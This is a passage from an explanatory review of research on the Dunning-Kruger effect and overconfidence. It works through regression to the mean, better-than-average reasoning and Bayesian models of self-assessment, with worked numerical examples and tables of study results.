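The same straight line relating estimates to scores fits the whole class, reproducing the average estimate of each quarter to within about 0.3 points. Estimates rose slowly with scores, so the lowest quarter, who scored furthest below the average, overestimated by 24 points.

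Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection. They accepted that regression was inevitable, but argued that it should produce errors of the same size at both ends, whereas their lowest quarter was nearly four times as far off as their highest. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, replied that regression is only part of the explanation. (Joachim Krueger and Justin Kruger are different people.) Most people also rate themselves above average, whatever their ability, which makes the errors larger at the bottom and smaller at the top.

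Suppose that self-ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with real percentiles and are equally spread out, and that the average self-rating is the 65th percentile instead of the 50th. People at the 12th percentile will then rate themselves, on average, at 65 + 0.3 × (12 − 50), or about 54, and people at the 87th at 65 + 0.3 × (87 − 50), or about 76. The first group's ratings are 42 points too high and the second group's are 11 points too low, the ratio of nearly four to one that Kruger and Dunning thought regression could not explain. If the average self-rating were 50, the two errors would be nearly equal, at 27 and 26 points.

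People's self-ratings are less spread out than their actual percentiles. In Kruger and Dunning's humour test, the standard deviation works out at about 18 points for self-ratings and 29 for percentiles. Accounting for this difference lowers the slope from 0.3 to 0.19 and moves the two self-ratings to 58 and 72, closer to what researchers usually find.

A correlation below 1 is not enough by itself to produce the pattern, though critics sometimes claim it is. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) showed this by simulation in *Study Report*. They gave 1,000 simulated people accurate test scores and self-estimates with random errors twice as large as the real differences between people. The correlation was only about 0.45, but the line stayed on the diagonal because the errors also made the estimates 2.2 times as spread out as the scores. The line's slope is the correlation times that ratio, and 0.45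 × 2.2 is about 1. To get the pattern with an accurate test, the simulated people also had to keep their estimates close to the average.

In Greenberg and Cobeta's survey of 1,817 Americans, the quarter who scored lowest on a set of intelligence tasks put themselves at the 63rd percentile, and the quarter who scored highest put themselves at the 70th. A simulation reproduced this pattern with only two assumptions, that people guess too close to the average and that they then add about 6 IQ points.

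### Easy and hard tests

If the height of the line depends on people's general optimism, a test that makes everyone pessimistic should make the weakest people look like the best judges of their own rank. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) tested this with trivia questions and a word game, in versions designed to seem easy or hard. According to Ehrlinger and colleagues, people's estimates of their rank depended heavily on the version and little on their performance. After an easy version, nearly everyone thought they had done well compared with others, so the weak performers were overconfident. After a hard version, nearly everyone thought they had done badly, so the weak performers were about right and the strong ones were far too modest.

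The worked example above gives the same reversal. If a hard test lowers the average self-rating from the 65th percentile to the 35th, people at the 12th percentile will rate themselves at the 24th, which is 12 points too high, and people at the 87th will rate themselves at the 46th, which is 41 points too low.

Ehrlinger and colleagues object that Kruger and Dunning's tests were not easy. Students averaged between 49% and 66% correct, and the lowest-scoring quarter got only 3% of the card problems right. But Burson and colleagues' account depends on how hard a test seems, and the card problems did not seem hard, since students who had solved almost none of them thought they had solved more than half.

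Their other objection is stronger. Burson and colleagues mainly explain why people misjudge their rank, which depends on guessing how others did, but weak students also overestimated their own scores on real exams of a familiar kind.

### Looking for extra blindness at the bottom

Both sides accept that weak performers overestimate themselves more than strong performers do. They disagree about whether weak performers are also worse at judging themselves than a single shallow line relating self-estimates to skill would predict. Researchers have tested this in several ways.

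Ehrlinger and colleagues corrected for luck in the test. Students' percentiles on the first psychology exam had a correlation of 0.52 with their percentiles on a second one. Dividing the slope of estimated against actual percentile by this figure estimates what the slope would be if the exam measured ability perfectly. The correction nearly doubled the slope, but from only about 0.17. The lowest quarter scored about 35 points below average, so an increase of about 0.15 in the slope reduced their overestimate of 49 percentile points by only about 5. This shows that bad luck on the exam is a small part of the pattern. It does not rule out the rest of Krueger and Mueller's explanation, because the corrected slope of about 0.3 is the one in the worked example, where nobody has any special blindness to their own ability.

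Another way to avoid double dipping is to use separate measures of skill. Dunning's 2022 article cites Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017), who sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses and compared their estimates with their results on a new exam. The pattern was somewhat weaker but remained. This too rules out luck on one test as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that weak students are worse at judging themselves.

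Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tested whether less able people are worse at judging their own ability, using 929 members of the public who rated their own intelligence and took a test. If they are, their self-ratings should be more scattered than other people's around the line relating self-ratings to test scores, and that line should bend. The study found much less evidence for either than Kruger and Dunning's account would suggest, and concluded that the effect was mostly an artefact. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected that they had converted people's answers to IQ points in equal steps, when a bell curve would probably have been more appropriate. On a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes about 4 IQ points, but moving from the 88th to the 98th takes about 13. The choice of scale can therefore change how scattered the answers look at either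 end.

Coutinho and colleagues' quiz avoids this problem because it had natural units. The line is straight, as the table shows, but the scatter is wider at the bottom. The standard deviation of students' estimates was 11.4 points in the lowest quarter and 8.3 in the highest. Some of that difference must come from the scale's upper limit, because students who expect 86 have little room to guess higher.

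Magnus and Peresetsky (2021), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, argue that the limits of the grading scale fully explain the effect. Someone who is sure to score 2 out of 100 can hardly underestimate, and someone who is sure to score 98 can hardly overestimate. They had 665 economics students in Moscow predict their statistics grade halfway through the exam, with a bonus point for coming within 3 points. Their model assumes that predictions equal the real grade plus random error but cannot go below 0 or above 100. It produced the usual pattern, in which low scorers overestimate their grades and high scorers underestimate theirs, without any psychological explanation.

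Magnus and Peresetsky's own data count against this explanation. The students' prediction errors had a standard deviation of about 13 points, and with errors of that size a student who scores 20 would hit the bottom of the scale only about 6% of the time. To make the curve fit closely, they had to assume errors of about 30 points. The ends of the scale probably matter for extreme scores, but they can't explain why a student who scores 47 expects 71.

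The best evidence for Kruger and Dunning's account is an experiment whose results regression cannot explain. After the card problems, they gave a random half of the students a short lesson in the logic behind them and the other half an unrelated task. Then everyone marked their own test and estimated their score again. In the lowest quarter, students who had the lesson lowered their average estimate from 5.3 right answers to 1.0, close to their actual average, while those without it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The test was the same both times, so only the students' knowledge had changed. For these problems, at least, the students had missed their errors because they didn't know the logic.

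Kruger and Dunning also argued that weak students were generally worse at recognising right and wrong answers, but the evidence for this is weaker. They counted how many of their own ten answers each student correctly judged to be right or wrong. A student who ticks every answer as right shows no self-knowledge, but scores 10 out of 10 if all the answers are right and 0 if all are wrong. High scorers therefore do well on this measure almost automatically. In a replication, Krueger and Mueller found no sign that differences in this kind of skill, or in any other variable they tried, explained why weak performers misjudged themselves more.

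Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the logic and grammar tests with thousands of people. In the model that best fitted the results, low performers were worse at judging whether their answers were correct.

### What survives

None of the objections changes the finding that confidence rises only slightly with skill. Dunning points out that students who expect a B− and get a D+ have misjudged themselves whatever the reason, and may go on to practise medicine with the same misjudgment. Regression to the mean and general optimism describe the pattern simply, but they do not explain why people know so little about their own ability or why they are optimistic.

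The claim that the least able are especially blind to their own mistakes holds for tasks like the card problems, where a wrong rule produces answers that look right. On an ordinary exam, though, most of the lowest quarter's error in judging themselves follows from a rule that applies to the whole class, and any extra blindness is small. Averages can also hide many people who judge themselves well. A critic whose team collected classroom data reports in Social Science Space that nearly 80% of unskilled students estimated their ability fairly well. The significance of that figure depends on how much error the estimates were allowed. Dunning complains that one such analysis, by Nuhfer and colleagues (2017), sorted people by whether they were more than 20 points overconfident, which is coarse enough to hide large errors.

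Kruger and Dunning expected weak performers to overestimate themselves at some tasks but not others. A poor golfer can see the ball land 50 yards off course, and most people know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs. To overestimate themselves, people need to know enough to produce an answer that seems plausible to them. When people have no idea how to begin, Kruger and Dunning expected them, if anything, to rate themselves below their peers.

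## What a rational learner would conclude from the same signals

People's estimates of their scores rise only slowly with their actual scores. Someone who reasoned perfectly from vague evidence would make many of the same errors, so this pattern alone doesn't show that people reason badly about how they have done. To find out how much of the pattern needs a psychological explanation, researchers work out what a perfectly rational person would believe after the same signals, then check whether real people differ.

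### Why good estimates are too moderate

Moore and Healy based their theory on a person who has just finished a quiz and does not yet know the score. The person expected some score beforehand and now also has a gut feeling about how it went, which Moore and Healy treat as the true score plus a random error. If the errors and the expectations follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average of the two:

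estimate = *w* × expected score + (1 − *w*) × gut feeling

The weight *w* is the variance of the gut feeling's error, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the scores the person thought possible beforehand. It is close to 0 for someone whose gut feelings are accurate and close to 1 for someone whose gut feelings are nearly worthless. (The formula printed in the paper has a larger *w*, which is the right weight for estimating the average score on the quiz. With it, people who saw their own score exactly would still not believe it, and Moore and Healy say elsewhere that they would.)

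Suppose Joan and Peter both expect to score 5, and *w* is one quarter. Joan scores 3 and Peter scores 8. Their gut feelings are right on average, so Joan's estimate will average 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.5, and Peter's will average 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 8 = 7.25. On average, Joan overestimates her score by half a point and Peter underestimates his by three-quarters of a point, though both reason perfectly.

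Rational estimates are right on average among people who make the same estimate. If quiz-takers' expectations match the real spread of scores, those who estimate 3.5 will score 3.5 on average. But researchers group people by their actual scores, which the quiz-takers don't know, so low scorers tend to overestimate their scores and high scorers to underestimate theirs. Unlike regression to the mean as a statistical artefact, this effect comes from how people form their estimates, and it would remain if the quiz measured ability perfectly.

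Moore and Healy's participants behaved roughly like this, but relied heavily on the evidence. Among people who had expected the same score, each extra point they scored raised their estimate by 0.86 points. Among people with the same actual score, each extra point they had expected raised it by only 0.08. They also relied on the evidence less when it was worse. Given their average expected score of 5.36, their estimates imply a *w* of about 17% on the hard quizzes and 6% on the easy ones. Moore and Healy suggest that people know whether they have named the capital of the United States correctly, but not whether they have named the best-selling album of all time.

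*Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (2025) proves, under looser assumptions than bell curves, that the average estimate lies between the prior and the truth, and that people who trust their signals more make estimates that are closer to the truth on average. Overprecision can therefore hide other errors. In Moore and Healy's experiment, ranges that people were about 90% sure of contained the true score only 73% of the time, and the people with the narrowest ranges over- and underestimated themselves least. The theory does not explain why people were so sure of their estimates.

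### How most drivers can rationally think they are above average

The same reasoning applies to rank. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, imagined a large population of drivers. A third are poor drivers, with an 80% chance of causing an accident in a given period, a third are average, with a 40% chance, and a third are good and never cause one. At first nobody knows which kind of driver they are.

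After one period, 60% of drivers have not caused an accident. They include all the good drivers, 60% of the average ones and 20% of the poor ones. By Bayes' rule, an accident-free driver has a 5 in 9 chance of being good, a 3 in 9 chance of being average and a 1 in 9 chance of being poor. That driver's expected accident rate is 22%, well below the 40% rate for all drivers. So 60% of the population have good reason to rate themselves above average. The other 40% know that they are not good drivers and have a two-thirds chance of being poor ones. These beliefs are correct on average, since the mean probability of being a good driver is 0.6 × 5/9, or one third, which is the actual share of good drivers.

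Benoît and Dubra proved that any share of a population short of 100% can rationally rate itself above the median. They concluded in the published version, *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), that surveys in which most people call themselves better than average cannot by themselves show that anyone is overconfident. The reason is a simple piece of accounting, which Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, set out as a rule. Suppose a share *x* of people each believe they have at least a probability *q* of being in the top *y* of the population. If their beliefs are right on average, at least *q* × *x* of the population must really be in the top *y*, so

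*q* × *x* ≤ *y*

People can rate themselves above the median even if they think they are only slightly more likely than not to be there. If 98% of people each give themselves a 51% chance of being in the top half, the product of the two percentages is 0.4998, just under the limit of 0.5. The other 2% must then be almost certain that they are in the bottom half.

A very easy test would produce these beliefs. If 99.96% of the top half and 96% of the bottom half pass it, passing has a likelihood ratio of about 1.04 and raises a person's probability of being in the top half from 50% to 51%. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) explain in *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias* that failing an easy test is strong evidence of low ability, but some low-ability people pass by luck, and everyone who passes becomes a little more confident in their ability.

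Nearly all people can rationally rate their expected skill above the actual skill of nearly everyone. Suppose that of 1,000 drivers, 990 are equally good, five are far better and five are far worse, and that only the worst five learn how skilled they are. Each of the other 995 has a small chance of being one of the best and no chance of being one of the worst, so their expected skill is slightly higher than an ordinary driver's. All 995 can then rationally rate their expected skill above the actual skill of 995 drivers, the 990 ordinary ones and the five worst.

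The accounting rule also implies that if people who place themselves in the top 20% think they have at least an even chance of being there, no more than 40% of a rational population can do so. In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson asked Swedish and American students to rank their own driving, and his results became the standard evidence that people overrate themselves. Benoît and Dubra found that the Swedish results were within the limits. For example, 66% of the Swedes placed themselves among the safest 40% of drivers, where the limit is 80%. The American results were not within the limits, since 46% of the Americans placed themselves in the top 20% for skill. But that is only 6 percentage points above the limit of 40%, compared with 26 points above 20%.

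The driver example also shows when rational people of different ability can be equally confident. All accident-free drivers have the same evidence, so the poor ones are as confident as the good ones. This is rational as long as their confidence is right for the group as a whole, and it is, since 5 in 9 of them are good drivers. The anagram players who passed training and went on do not meet this condition, because as a group they greatly overrated their chances.

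Across the whole population, confidence still rises with ability. On average, poor drivers think they have an 11% chance of being good, average drivers 33% and good drivers 56%, because poor drivers are less likely to avoid an accident. If people interpret signals correctly, average confidence can be equal across ability levels only when the signals carry no information, in which case everybody keeps the belief they started with.

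### Are people more confident than this allows?

Benoît and colleagues tested the rule on 129 people recruited through Carnegie Mellon University, who were about to take a 20-question test of easy puzzles. Participants could win $10 by ranking high enough on the test or by drawing a blue chip from a bag with known odds.

Seventy-four percent of people preferred betting that they would finish in the top half to entering a draw with a 50% chance of winning. Researchers have usually taken such results to mean that this share of people place themselves in the top half, but 22% of those who bet on themselves switched to the draw when its odds rose to 60%, so many of them were not very sure. In total, 64% bet on themselves against the 60% draw, while the limit for a rational population was 83%. Similarly, 52% bet on finishing in the top 30% against a 50% draw, when the limit was 60%.

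The participants' actual ranks were a stricter test. If they were rational, at least half of those who bet on reaching the top 30% should have reached it, but only 33% did. A rational group would do this badly less than 1% of the time. Of those who bet on the top half against the 60% draw, 55% were right, which is close enough to 60% that bad luck could explain the difference.

In a second experiment, Benoît and colleagues asked 74 students to state their exact chance of finishing in the top half of a similar test. The students were paid by a method that rewards honest answers, at least for people who care only about money. Their answers averaged 67%. In a rational population the average must be 50%, or at most 52% here, because students could only give even numbers.

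The students had first taken a practice quiz of five questions. Seven of them got two or fewer right. The results for the others were:

| Practice score | Students | Average stated chance of finishing in the top half | Actually finished in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 14 | 68% | 36% |
| 4 of 5 | 22 | 69% | 41% |
| 5 of 5 | 31 | 71% | 71% |

Students with full marks on the practice quiz judged their chances of success correctly. Those who had missed one or two questions had much worse chances, but their lower scores barely reduced the confidence they reported.

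Some of the excess is probably not a mistake, because people like betting on themselves and will give up some money to do so. To remove this motive, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, had participants choose between betting on themselves at one task and betting on themselves at another. Participants then put their chance of being in the top half at 54% on average, still significantly above 50%. The usual method, used in the second experiment, inflated people's answers by 18%. Benoît and colleagues estimate that motives other than money account for at least 68% of the overconfidence normally measured with that method.

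Other experiments have also found more confidence than the benchmark allows. Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True Overconfidence*, asked people for their complete beliefs about where they ranked, including how likely they thought each position was. They found considerable overplacement in several domains, both on average and for individuals. (Christoph Merkle is not the Merkle who analysed the hard-easy effect.)

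Burks and colleagues studied 1,016 trainee truck drivers who took an intelligence test and a numeracy test. Before and after each test, the trainees guessed which fifth of their group they would be in, and earned $2 for each correct guess. If people name the fifth they consider most likely, then among those who say "the top fifth", more must really be in the top fifth than in any other. This was not true of the trainees. Of those who scored above the median for social dominance, 55% placed themselves in the top fifth on the intelligence test, compared with 33% of the rest, although 20% of each group belonged there. Burks and colleagues conclude that people overstate their rank mainly to impress others.

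The evidence for a bias is mixed. Before their quizzes, Moore and Healy's participants expected the same score, 5.36, for themselves and for a randomly chosen participant, as a rational group would. In 2013, Benoît and colleagues thought it was still unclear how common and how large overplacement was. Swift, an economist at Hong Kong Baptist University, doubts that any of these studies prove a bias. He points out that people often don't know how much information there was to learn, and argues that rational people in that position can look overconfident.

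### Reasoning well from a wrong idea of the signal

A person who reasons correctly and judges their own ability accurately can also fail these tests by being wrong about what the quiz measures. Benoît and colleagues imagine a large group taking a quiz that the group believes measures logical ability perfectly. Based on past experience, 40% of them correctly think they have an even chance of being in the top 30% for logic. But the quiz is badly designed and its scores are random, so only 30% of these people score in the top 30%, not the half they expected.

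People can misread the signals they use to judge themselves, much as Clare could misread her warm-up questions. Suppose someone starts out thinking they are equally likely to have high or low ability, and after each task they either feel successful or don't. People of high ability feel successful 90% of the time and people of low ability 85%. After this person feels successful three times in a row, the odds that they have high ability are (0.9 / 0.85)³, or about 1.19 to 1, a probability of 54%.

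Now suppose the person thinks that people of low ability feel successful only 30% of the time. They would then give each felt success a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3, or 3, and three successes would give odds of 27 to 1, a 96% probability of high ability. The person has applied Bayes' rule correctly in both cases. Only the assumed rate differs, and few people have any good way to check it.

Failures hardly help the learner, because they are rare. The next table accounts for every combination of felt successes and failures on three tasks and shows the average resulting belief at each level of ability.

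| | Knows that weak people feel successful 85% of the time | Thinks they feel successful 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in high ability after three felt successes | 54% | 96% |
| Average belief among people of high ability | 51% | 84% |
| Average belief among people of low ability | 49% | 78% |

In both columns, people of low ability end up almost as confident as people of high ability. Everyone's confidence stays close to 50%, the true share of high-ability people, if they understand the signal correctly, but everyone becomes confident if they misunderstand it.

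More experience makes the mistake worse. Someone of low ability feels successful 85% of the time, which is much closer to the 90% they expect of able people than to the 30% they expect of weak ones, so over many tasks they become almost certain that they are able. If they knew how often able and weak people really feel successful, they would eventually learn the truth, but they would need about 240 tasks, on average, to become 95% sure that their ability is low.

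The average belief in a population can drift in this way only if people are wrong about their signals. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) studies people who only partly trust what they have been told about where a signal comes from, and gives a formula for the drift when there are two possible signals:

average belief − prior = (how often the good signal really occurs − how often people expect it) × (belief after the good signal − belief after the bad one)

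Here, half the population has high ability and felt success occurs 87.5% of the time, but the mistaken learner expects it 60% of the time. One felt success raises that learner's belief that they have high ability from 50% to 75%, and one felt failure lowers it to 12.5%. After one task, the average belief therefore rises by 0.275 × 0.625, or about 17 percentage points, from 50% to 67%.

"Rational" can mean that people reason correctly from what they believe about a signal, or that those beliefs are also correct. The Bayesian benchmark requires both correct reasoning and correct beliefs. Average confidence far above the base rate shows that something is wrong, but not whether people misread their signals, started out too optimistic or reasoned badly.

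### A model of people marking their own answers

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), use "rational" in the weaker sense. They assume that people reason correctly from their own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. They wanted to find out whether this is enough to explain the Dunning–Kruger pattern, or whether low performers must also be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

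The model starts with the Rasch curve, a standard formula in educational testing for the chance that a person solves a question:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of solving a question is 50%. Peter, who solves 80% of questions, has an ability about 1.4 units above their difficulty, and Joan, who solves 30%, is about 0.85 units below it. On a multiple-choice test with five options, the curve starts at 20% instead of 0 because people who know nothing can guess.

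Test-takers do not see which answers were right, only which ones seemed right. The model therefore adds an error rate, written ε, which is the chance that a person is wrong about whether they solved a question. An answer seems right if it is right and the person recognises this, or if it is wrong and the person doesn't notice:

chance that an answer seems right = (1 − ε) × chance it is right + ε × chance it is wrong

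With an error rate of 0.4 and no guessing, 46% of Joan's answers seem right to her (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) and 56% of Peter's seem right to him (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). Peter's share of correct answers is 50 percentage points higher than Joan's, but his share of answers that seem right is only 10 points higher. An error rate of ε multiplies the gap by 1 − 2ε, so the gap disappears at an error rate of 0.5, when the signals are no more accurate than a coin toss.

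At an error rate of 0.4, the feeling of being right is weak evidence of ability. A question that Clare knows she has solved has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, but one that only seems right has a ratio of 0.56 / 0.46, or 1.2. If she again starts from even odds, a 20-question test should change her estimate only a little. If 11 answers seem right, which is about what Peter would expect, she should put her chance of having Peter's ability at 58%. If nine seem right, about what Joan would expect, she should put it at 38%.

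In Jansen and colleagues' model, people combine these weak signals with a prior belief about their ability, a bell curve. They also allow for not knowing exactly how hard the questions were. In simulations, each part of the model had a visible effect on the line relating estimated scores to true ones:

- With an error rate of 0, low scorers already overestimated themselves and high scorers slightly underestimated themselves, because their priors pulled the estimates towards the middle.
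- A more optimistic prior raised the whole line, so that low scorers were further off than high scorers, as in Kruger and Dunning's results.
- A higher error rate made the line flatter.

So the basic pattern does not require low performers to have any special blindness. To represent Kruger and Dunning's own explanation, Jansen and colleagues made a second version of the model in which the error rate falls as the score rises:

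error rate = ε₀ − α × share of questions answered correctly

Here ε₀ is the error rate of someone who gets everything wrong, and α is how much lower that rate is for someone who gets everything right. If α is 0, this is the same as the constant version. If α is positive, the line is flatter at the bottom, where people learn least from their answers, and steeper at the top.

### What 7,000 test-takers showed

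The two versions differ most for people with very high or very low scores. Earlier researchers had averaged their results by quarters of the class, which leaves only four points, and both versions fit those about equally well. Jansen and colleagues therefore recruited about 4,000 people for each of two tests on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used Kruger and Dunning's grammar and logical reasoning questions, or the closest versions they could get, with 20 five-option questions per test. They removed people who failed a check on the instructions or finished in under five minutes, so that low scores would not simply be due to inattention.

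| | Grammar | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score (out of 20) | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average estimated score | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Average estimated percentile | 58 | 52 |
| Best constant error rate | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Best falling error rate, from a score of 0 to a score of 20 | 0.45 to 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.35 |
| BIC, constant error rate | 19,303 | 19,847 |
| BIC, falling error rate | 19,274 | 19,798 |

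The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how badly a model fits, with a penalty for each extra parameter, so lower is better. The version with a falling error rate had the lower BIC on both the grammar and logic tests. A likelihood-ratio test of whether the extra parameter improves the fit by more than chance would gave 37 for grammar and 57 for logic, where anything above 3.84 is significant. Separately from the model, a curved line fitted the data better than a straight one for both grammar and logic.

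These results are strong evidence that the line bends, but the bend is small. Letting the error rate fall with ability reduced the squared prediction errors by about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. The model's typical error in predicting a person's grammar estimate fell from 3.76 questions to 3.74. The example of Joan and Peter shows why. With the fitted grammar values, and again ignoring guessing, Joan's error rate would be 0.42 and Peter's 0.37. About 47% of her answers would seem right to her and 58% of his to him, compared with 46% and 56% when both have an error rate of 0.4. Most of the flatness comes from the high error rate that everyone shares, and low performers' somewhat higher rate adds a little to it.

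An effect this small is hard to detect without thousands of people, which may be why smaller studies found little sign of it. Even these samples included few people with extreme scores, so there is the least evidence where the two versions of the model differ most.

Jansen and colleagues inferred the error rate from the shape of the line rather than measuring it directly, and other causes can produce the same shape. If people are very sure of their ability before the test, their estimates will also change little with their scores. The researchers kept the width of the prior fixed and varied only the error rate, and they accept that their conclusion is about how much people learn from their performance, whatever the cause. Low performers might be worse at spotting their mistakes, or might rely more on what they already believed. Asking for a confidence rating after each answer would help distinguish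 these explanations.

They also used the test score as the measure of ability. Someone who guesses every answer on a 20-question test with five options per question will get 4 right on average, so differences between scores of 2 and 6 are largely luck, and nobody could estimate them accurately. The guessing term in the model should account for much of this effect, but it assumes that people who don't know an answer choose at random among all five options.

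Finally, the model assumes that people know how unreliable their feelings are and discount them accordingly. Low performers who do this will stay close to the estimate they had before the test, while those who trust their feelings too much will become more confident with every answer that seems right. Both can end up expecting about the same score as people who did much better. Jansen and colleagues asked everyone to estimate their score before and after the test. Comparing the two estimates would show how much people's estimates had changed, but their analyses use only the later estimates.

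## Doubt as a source of imagined success

The test-takers in the last two models judged themselves by answers they had already given. But the anagram players overrated their chances at the harder levels before they had solved anything. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues object that models like Moore and Healy's cannot explain errors people make before a task begins. They propose that people use their own doubt as evidence, which requires no performance.

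An "intuitive Bayesian" applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to whatever comes to mind, one item after another. Someone unsure of a belief tests it against the most obvious objection, which is the imagined opposite of what they expect. They wrongly count this objection, called the contrarian signal, as evidence. The people who imagine success are those who expect to fail, so imagined success is, if anything, a sign of low ability.

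### The formulas

Let *p* be a person's estimate of their chance of success before any doubt, and *μ* the weight they give it, between 0 and 1. The remaining weight, 1 − *μ*, goes to the imagined outcome, which counts as 1 if it is a success and 0 if it is a failure. This gives two formulas:

if the person expects to succeed: confidence = *μp*

if the person expects to fail: confidence = *μp* + (1 − *μ*)

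The weight on the estimate, *μ*, depends on how well founded the estimate is. If it rests on the equivalent of *ν* observations, the imagined outcome counts as one more, so *μ* = *ν* / (*ν* + 1). The weight is 0.8 when *ν* is 4 and 0.5 when *ν* is 1.

Suppose Joan thinks she has a 30% chance of passing the next stage of a game, Peter thinks he has an 80% chance, and both have a *μ* of 0.8. Joan imagines passing and reports 0.8 × 30 + 20 = 44%, while Peter imagines failing and reports 0.8 × 80 = 64%. Doubt has narrowed the gap between their estimates from 50 percentage points to 20.

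In the anagram game, "expecting to fail" means thinking the chance of success is too low to make continuing worthwhile. How low is too low depends on the prizes, so the cutoff need not be 50%.

Lévy-Garboua and colleagues estimate the weights from three averages, using the confidence that players reported after round four:

| Group and level | Passed | Average confidence | Imagined outcome | Weight on it (1 − *μ*) |
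|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ability third, training level | 98% | 79% | Failure | 19% |
| Low-ability third, middle level | 4% | 45% | Success | 43% |
| Low-ability third, high level | 1% | 34% | Success | 33% |

For the first row, *μ* is 79 / 98, or 0.81. For the second, 4*μ* + 100 × (1 − *μ*) must equal 45, so *μ* is 0.57. Imagined success at the harder levels therefore distorted confidence about twice as much as imagined failure did at the easy level.

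### Several biases from one assumption

The hard-easy effect follows directly. On an easy task most people expect to succeed, so they imagine failing and report too little confidence. On a hard task most expect to fail, so they imagine succeeding and report too much. For a whole group,

average confidence = *μ* × average chance + (1 − *μ*) × share who expect to fail

The average reported chance of passing is higher than the average actual chance whenever the share of people who expect to fail is larger than the average actual chance. If 20% of people can pass a level, 60% expect to fail it and *μ* is 0.8, people will report a chance of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28% on average.

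The Dunning-Kruger pattern comes from applying the same formulas to people of different ability at one level. Weaker people raise their estimates and stronger people lower theirs. Doubt can even make two people equally confident, if they are on opposite sides of the dividing line and their chances of success differ by (1 − *μ*) / *μ*. With a *μ* of 0.8, that difference is 25 percentage points, so people with chances of 40% and 65% would both report 52%. With the middle-level weight of 0.57, it is about 75 points.

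This could also explain why players hardly distinguished the wall from the hill. A player good enough to try the hill but not the wall would imagine failing on the hill and succeeding on the wall, and could end up more confident about the harder path. The data are ambiguous. Compared with otherwise similar wall players, hill players were about 4 points more confident about the middle level after round four, but about 5 points less confident just before starting that level.

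Overprecision follows because the imagined outcome adds an observation, whether it is a success or a failure. Someone whose estimate rests on two observations feels as sure as if it rested on three. In this model people can be too sure of their estimates but never too unsure, and Lévy-Garboua and colleagues note that Moore and Healy cite no study that found the opposite error. The anagram game cannot test this directly, because players gave a single percentage and didn't say how sure they were of it.

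All of this holds even if *p* is exactly right and people have no wish to think well of themselves. The model treats good and bad outcomes alike.

### How confidence changes with experience

As players solve anagrams, they collect real evidence too. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues treat it as a number of cues, *τ*, of which *X* point towards success. The new confidence combines three things:

new confidence = [(*ν* + 1) × old confidence + *X* + (*D*new − *D*old)] / (*ν* + *τ* + 1)

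*D* is the imagined outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The new imagined outcome replaces the old one, so the last term is zero unless the person has changed their mind about whether it is worth going on.

Suppose Clare will go on if she thinks her chance of success is above 50%. She starts with an estimate of 60%, worth four observations. Because she plans to go on, she imagines failing, which counts as one more observation, and she reports 2.4 / 5 = 48%. Then two cues point to failure, and her estimate falls to 2.4 / 6 = 40%. Now she plans to stop, so she imagines succeeding and reports (2.4 + 1) / 7 = 49%. Her stated confidence has risen slightly even though her real estimate has fallen by 20 points.

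The reverse happens to someone who starts at 40%. They plan to stop, imagine succeeding and report 52%. Two cues that point to success raise their estimate to 60%, so they plan to continue, but they now imagine failing and report 51%. The model therefore predicts equally weak reactions to good and bad news, because news that changes a person's plan also changes which outcome they imagine, and this counteracts the effect of the news on the confidence they report.

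People who keep their plans after the news react almost like ordinary Bayesians. If Clare had still thought it worthwhile to go on at 40%, she would have reported 2.4 / 7, or 34%. The model's special form of conservatism therefore applies only to people who change their plans.

### The regression test

Lévy-Garboua and colleagues tested the equation by predicting each player's confidence from their previous confidence and their results in between:

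| | Training level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on confidence before round one, when predicting confidence after round four | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Weight on confidence after round four, when predicting confidence after training | Not asked | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Points gained by solving five or six anagrams in each of rounds 1–4, against three or fewer | 29 | 19 | 13 |
| The same for rounds 5–9 | Not asked | 12 | 7 (barely significant) |

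"Illusory signals of success" interprets the high weights on earlier confidence as evidence for Bayesian updating over "adaptive expectations", in which people base their confidence on their latest results and largely forget what they believed before. The weights also rise with difficulty, as they should if players understand that solving easy anagrams is better evidence about the training level than about the harder levels.

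Lévy-Garboua and colleagues also calculate how much weight players gave the training relative to their beliefs before the game. For the middle level, four rounds counted 16% as much as those beliefs, and all nine counted 51% as much. Nine rounds thus had about three times the weight of four, although there were only 2.25 times as many. The researchers see this as indirect evidence of overprecision. But the four-round figure comes from all 410 players, while the nine-round figure relies partly on the 275 who went on, so the difference may only reflect which players continued.

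A high weight on earlier confidence only weakly supports the theory, because it would also appear if people remembered the number they had typed and adjusted it a little, or if some players were more optimistic than others throughout. The regressions also leave out (*D*new − *D*old), the only part of the equation that comes from doubt. The researchers could have estimated who had changed plans and checked whether those players reacted less to their results.

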